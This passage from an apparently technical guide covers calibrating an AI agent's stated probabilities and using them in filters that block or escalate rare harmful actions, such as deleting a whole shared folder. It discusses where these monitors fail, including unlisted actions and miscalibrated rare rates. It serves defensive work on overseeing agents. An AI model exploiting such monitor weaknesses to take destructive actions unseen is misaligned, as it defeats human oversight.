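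It is less certain that these methods transfer to agents' actions. In King and colleagues' study of coding agents, a second model's average token likelihood did not separate successful attempts from failed ones. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.53 between a model's behaviour and the average behaviour of other models. That is strong enough to suggest where an agent might misbehave, but much too weak to estimate a rate of one in a thousand.

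### Rescaling written probabilities

Recalibration keeps the written numbers and adjusts them with a formula fitted on cases where the right values are known. The simplest version applies a temperature T to the stated distribution:

q(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σ p(j)^(1/T)

Here p(i) is the written probability of action i, and the sum runs over the list. As with token probabilities, a temperature below 1 concentrates the distribution and one above 1 spreads it out. For a single confidence, the list is "right" and "wrong". A temperature of 2 corrects a model that writes 0.9 when it should write 0.75, since √0.9 / (√0.9 + √0.1) = 0.75.

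On the shared drive, the model's numbers are too spread out. At a temperature of 0.5, the formula squares each number and divides by the total, 0.365:

| Action | Staff | Written | T = 0.5 | T = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive old files | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.685 | 0.804 |
| Ask the owner | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.247 | 0.174 |
| Delete duplicates | 0.099 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.022 |
| Delete the whole folder | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.0008 |

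A temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of deleting the folder below a floor of 0.01, and it reduces the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.1 deletes the folder from 50% to 7%. The total variation distance from the staff's behaviour barely changes, from 0.10 to 0.09. A temperature of one third gets the probability of deletion about right but raises the distance to 0.20, because it makes archiving far too likely. No single temperature fits both the common actions and the rare one, so a developer who picks the temperature with the best average fit may leave the rare action's probability badly wrong.

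Temperature scaling cannot restore an action the model left off its list, because there is no number to rescale, and it leaves a written zero at zero. It also cannot reorder the candidates, because raising two numbers to the same positive power keeps the larger one larger. A top-k cut therefore keeps the same actions at every temperature. If the model has ranked deleting the folder above asking the owner, the developer needs more information than the written numbers to reverse that order.

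### A comparison in a maze

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared written, sampled and recalibrated probabilities on one task. Two agents had to cross a 6 × 6 maze together, each with a map that hid half of the cells. Before every move, they took turns sending four short messages, then made the move the last message favoured. One wrong move ended the attempt.

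In one version, each message was a single proposed move. In another, the prompt asked for the probability that each of the four moves was correct, and the message contained the model's written probabilities. Each maze had only one solution, so these could properly sum to 1. In a third, the model answered ten times and the message gave the share of answers for each direction. Those shares measured how often the model chose each move rather than the probability that the move was correct.

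Written probabilities helped GPT-4.1-mini slightly. For GPT-5, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, they did no better than single moves. The researchers then trained a small neural network on 100 mazes to correct the written numbers, using the written distribution and the previous message as inputs. They tested it on 30 other mazes, with ten attempts each. After four messages, the correction had at least doubled the average success rate of all four models.

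For GPT-4.1-mini, ten samples worked about as well as the correction but cost roughly ten times as much. For GPT-5.4-nano, they worked no better than the written numbers, and its sampled frequencies were highly overconfident except when all ten answers agreed. If a model keeps making the same mistake, the wrong move will have a high sampled frequency, and more samples will only measure that frequency more precisely.

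Much of the correction's benefit may have come from a regularity in the mazes, which ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. The researchers tried a crude rule that ignored the maze and replaced the model's numbers with 0.5 for down and 0.5 for right whenever the model favoured up or left. This rule worked about as well as the neural network for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly worse for GPT-5.

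A correction trained on ordinary office requests could likewise learn which actions are usual and lower the probabilities of all the others. That would improve the average result and help block unusual harmful actions. But it would also block unusual actions that are right, as the crude rule does in the 3% of moves that should go up or left. An office agent also lacks the fixed set of four actions that the network can learn in a maze.

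Written numbers can also drift towards a number the model has just read. Shi and colleagues describe this, for a choice between two actions, as:

r = ½ + c(p − ½) + λ(s − ½)

Here p is the probability the model should report, s is the earlier number, r is the probability the model writes, c is its degree of overconfidence and λ is how strongly the earlier number influences r. If c is 1.5, λ is 0.5 and p is 0.60, the model writes 0.80 after reading 0.80, and 0.50 after reading 0.20. A formula can correct for the earlier number's influence, but only if it uses that number as well as the written one. In an action filter, the developer can avoid the problem by hiding the agent's confidence from the model that writes the probabilities.

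### Training for better confidence

With access to a model's weights, a developer can train it to state more accurate confidence. ConfTuner reads the probability that the model gives to each possible confidence from 0 to 100 after an answer, and trains on a version of the Brier score:

loss = Σ q(i) × (y − i/100)²

Here q(i) is the probability of writing i, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model writes 90 with probability 0.7 and 50 with probability 0.3. The loss is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.082 if the answer is right and 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.642 if it is wrong. Li and colleagues proved that the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes the value closest to its true chance of being right. In principle, minimising the expected loss would also stop the number from varying between calls.

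Training used 2,000 examples and took four minutes on four graphics processors. Over five sets of questions, the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.277 to 0.108, and its AUROC rose from 0.592 to 0.674. The gain was smaller for Qwen2.5 7B, whose ECE fell from 0.378 to 0.287.

Reasoning models are harder to correct because they rarely state low confidence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three such models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence, but a model learns only from the numbers it writes, so one that writes 0.2 once in a thousand responses has almost no chance to learn when 0.2 would be right. In one training run, ECE fell but AUROC did not improve, because the model's stated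 confidence mostly moved between a few high values.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target halfway between the share of right answers and its own result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, a right response gets a target of 0.70 and a wrong one 0.20. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 0.40, the true success rate. The training data contain equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns reasoning only from the right responses but learns confidence from both right and wrong ones.

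On eight sets of questions outside mathematics, the method had these effects:

| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then the same reinforcement learning | 0.182 | 0.713 |

CalibSFT alone made confidence better calibrated but worse at ranking unfamiliar questions, so a filter that sends the least certain actions to a person would have chosen them less reliably.

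SAGE trains a model to report how much its answers vary, whether or not they are right. The model answers a question 20 times, and software scores the similarity of every pair of responses and lowers the score if their final answers differ. An entropy formula turns these scores into one target, which is 0 if all the responses are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training on this target raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and correctness from 0.13 to 0.62 on trivia questions, and from 0.07 to 0.57 on a multiple-choice test.

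The formula estimates uncertainty across a group of responses, not the probability of any action. In the default setting, two responses with almost identical wording but contradictory answers still have a similarity of about 0.8. For a group of those two responses, the formula gives an uncertainty of 0.47, although the answers are split as evenly as possible, with a frequency of 0.50 each. A filter could use this number to detect an unstable decision, but not to identify which action is rare. The researchers also warn that a model can be stable and wrong.

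### Training a model to sample what it states

Training can also do the opposite and change the model's behaviour to match a stated distribution. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. When a prompt described a distribution, the model could usually name its type and parameters correctly, but its samples were far from matching it. For example, when the prompt said that a coin lands heads with probability 0.005, the model gave "heads" a token probability of 0.678. Changing the sampling temperature cannot fix this, because heads remains more likely than tails at every setting.

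The researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that draws a group of responses to the same prompt, gives each a reward, and makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Rewarding responses by how well the whole group matches the target distribution would teach the model nothing, because every response in the group would get the same reward and none would be above average.

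They instead rewarded each response according to its own outcome:

reward = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share among the other responses)

In their worked example, the targets for A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a group of six responses contains three As, one B, one C and one invalid reply:

| Outcome | Target | Share among the other five | Reward | Reward minus group average |
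|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (three times) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The update makes B and C more likely, and A and invalid replies less likely. Arabi and colleagues proved that, before GRPO subtracts the group average, the expected update reduces the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the targets. They leave each response out of its own count because including it would push the model towards fewer outcomes.

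The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. The researchers also tried a reward that depended only on whether an outcome was too common or too rare. In a group of 64, any outcome that appears among the other 63 responses has a share of at least 0.016. An outcome with a target of either 0.001 or 0.01 therefore counts as too rare whenever it is absent and too common whenever it appears. Under this reward, the model would settle at a probability of about 0.011 for both targets.

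After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the probability of heads for the 0.005 coin fell from 0.678 to 0.041. The table shows results for 100 distributions of types the model had not seen in training. The error is the total variation distance beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws. The last two columns are scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

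| Method | Median error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 0.518 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Best temperature for each distribution | 0.478 | 0.584 | 0.512 |
| Supervised training on the target probabilities | 0.406 | 0.482 | 0.281 |
| Training with the new reward | 0.376 | 0.583 | 0.528 |

Verbalized Sampling helped little because this model wrote inaccurate lists. Their median distance from the target was 0.71, whereas Jang and colleagues found a mean of 0.03 for GPT-4o on simpler tasks. Models evidently differ in how well they can write down a distribution that the prompt describes.

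In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model on survey answers and on draws of coloured balls from an urn. This removed 61% to 72% of the error on an unseen task, the book preferences collected by Meister and colleagues, and 56% to 69% when the prompt left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them. This is encouraging for using models to imitate a range of human behaviour, although the MMLU score fell by 2.1 points.

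Rare outcomes remain a problem. The trained model's 0.041 for heads is a large improvement, but still eight times the target, and it would pass a floor of 0.01. Subtracting the group average also biases training slightly towards common outcomes. The paper's formula implies that, with groups of 64, the ideal end point of training for this coin is no heads. If heads stood for a harmful action, a filter would get the wrong rate from either 0.041 or zero.

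An agent trained this way would at least act in line with a distribution it was given, but whether that is desirable depends on the distribution. If the model writes 0.05 as the probability of deleting the folder when the staff's rate is 0.001, training the agent to follow its own numbers would make it delete the folder in one run out of twenty.

### Testing the numbers before using them

A developer can check written probabilities on a closed action set, a fixed list of actions that covers everything the agent can do in the test. Suppose the developer takes 200 decisions from an office agent's records and gives each a list of lettered actions, with "something else" as the last option. The developer uses half of the decisions to fit temperatures and thresholds. The other half are used only for testing. Decisions from the same task should stay in the same half, or the test will be too easy.

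For each decision, the developer collects all three kinds of number. The model writes its probabilities in several separate calls, with the options in a different order each time, to show how much they vary. The agent then makes the decision 50 times on a copy of the drive, which gives sampled frequencies. If the interface allows it, the developer also reads the token probabilities of the option letters, averaged over several reasoning traces if the agent reasons first. With a closed model, a second model can supply token probabilities, but the developer should record them as the second model's.

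The next step is to compare each number with the quantity that the filter needs:

| Intended meaning | What to compare with | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent takes the action | Sampled frequencies from new runs | Total variation distance |
| How often the staff take it | Records of the staff's decisions | Total variation distance |
| Whether it is right | Judgements by people who know the task | Brier score, ECE and AUROC |

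Small samples make accurate probabilities look less accurate than they are. Even 50 draws from the staff's own distribution on the shared drive would differ from it by about 0.07 on average, so a measured distance of 0.10 may be mostly noise. Calibration measures have the same problem. Shi and colleagues grouped whole distributions into bins, with ten intervals for each of the four moves. Many bins are likely to hold only one or two decisions, and a perfectly calibrated probability of 0.6 appears to be off by 0.4 or 0.6 when its bin holds a single decision.

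Rare harmful actions need a separate check because they hardly affect any of these averages. The developer should list every harmful action with its written probability and the best available estimate of its true rate, and compare the two as a ratio. The test should include situations that make a harmful action more likely, such as a full drive with one huge folder. If the agent deletes a folder 5% of the time in one of these situations, there is a 92% chance of seeing it happen at least once in 50 runs. An action with a rate of 0.001 usually won't appear in that many runs, and if the staff's records are also too short to show it, the developer has no basis for a floor at that level. A rule that always sends folder deletions to a person is safer, since it needs no probability.

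Finally, the developer runs the whole filter and counts its decisions. In an invented test, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Letting a harmful action through costs 100 times as much as stopping a good one:

| Filter | Mean distance from the staff's behaviour | Harmful actions passed | Good actions stopped | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor on written numbers | 0.10 | 18 | 5 | 1,805 |
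| Floor on recalibrated numbers | 0.12 | 3 | 90 | 390 |
| Send everything to a person | None | 0 | 980 | 980 |

The written numbers match the staff's behaviour slightly better overall than the recalibrated numbers, but they lead to much worse decisions. The filter that uses them costs more than having a person check every action. The comparison should also include a simple rule that uses no probabilities, such as stopping every deletion. In the maze, a similarly simple rule did as well as a trained correction for one of the models.
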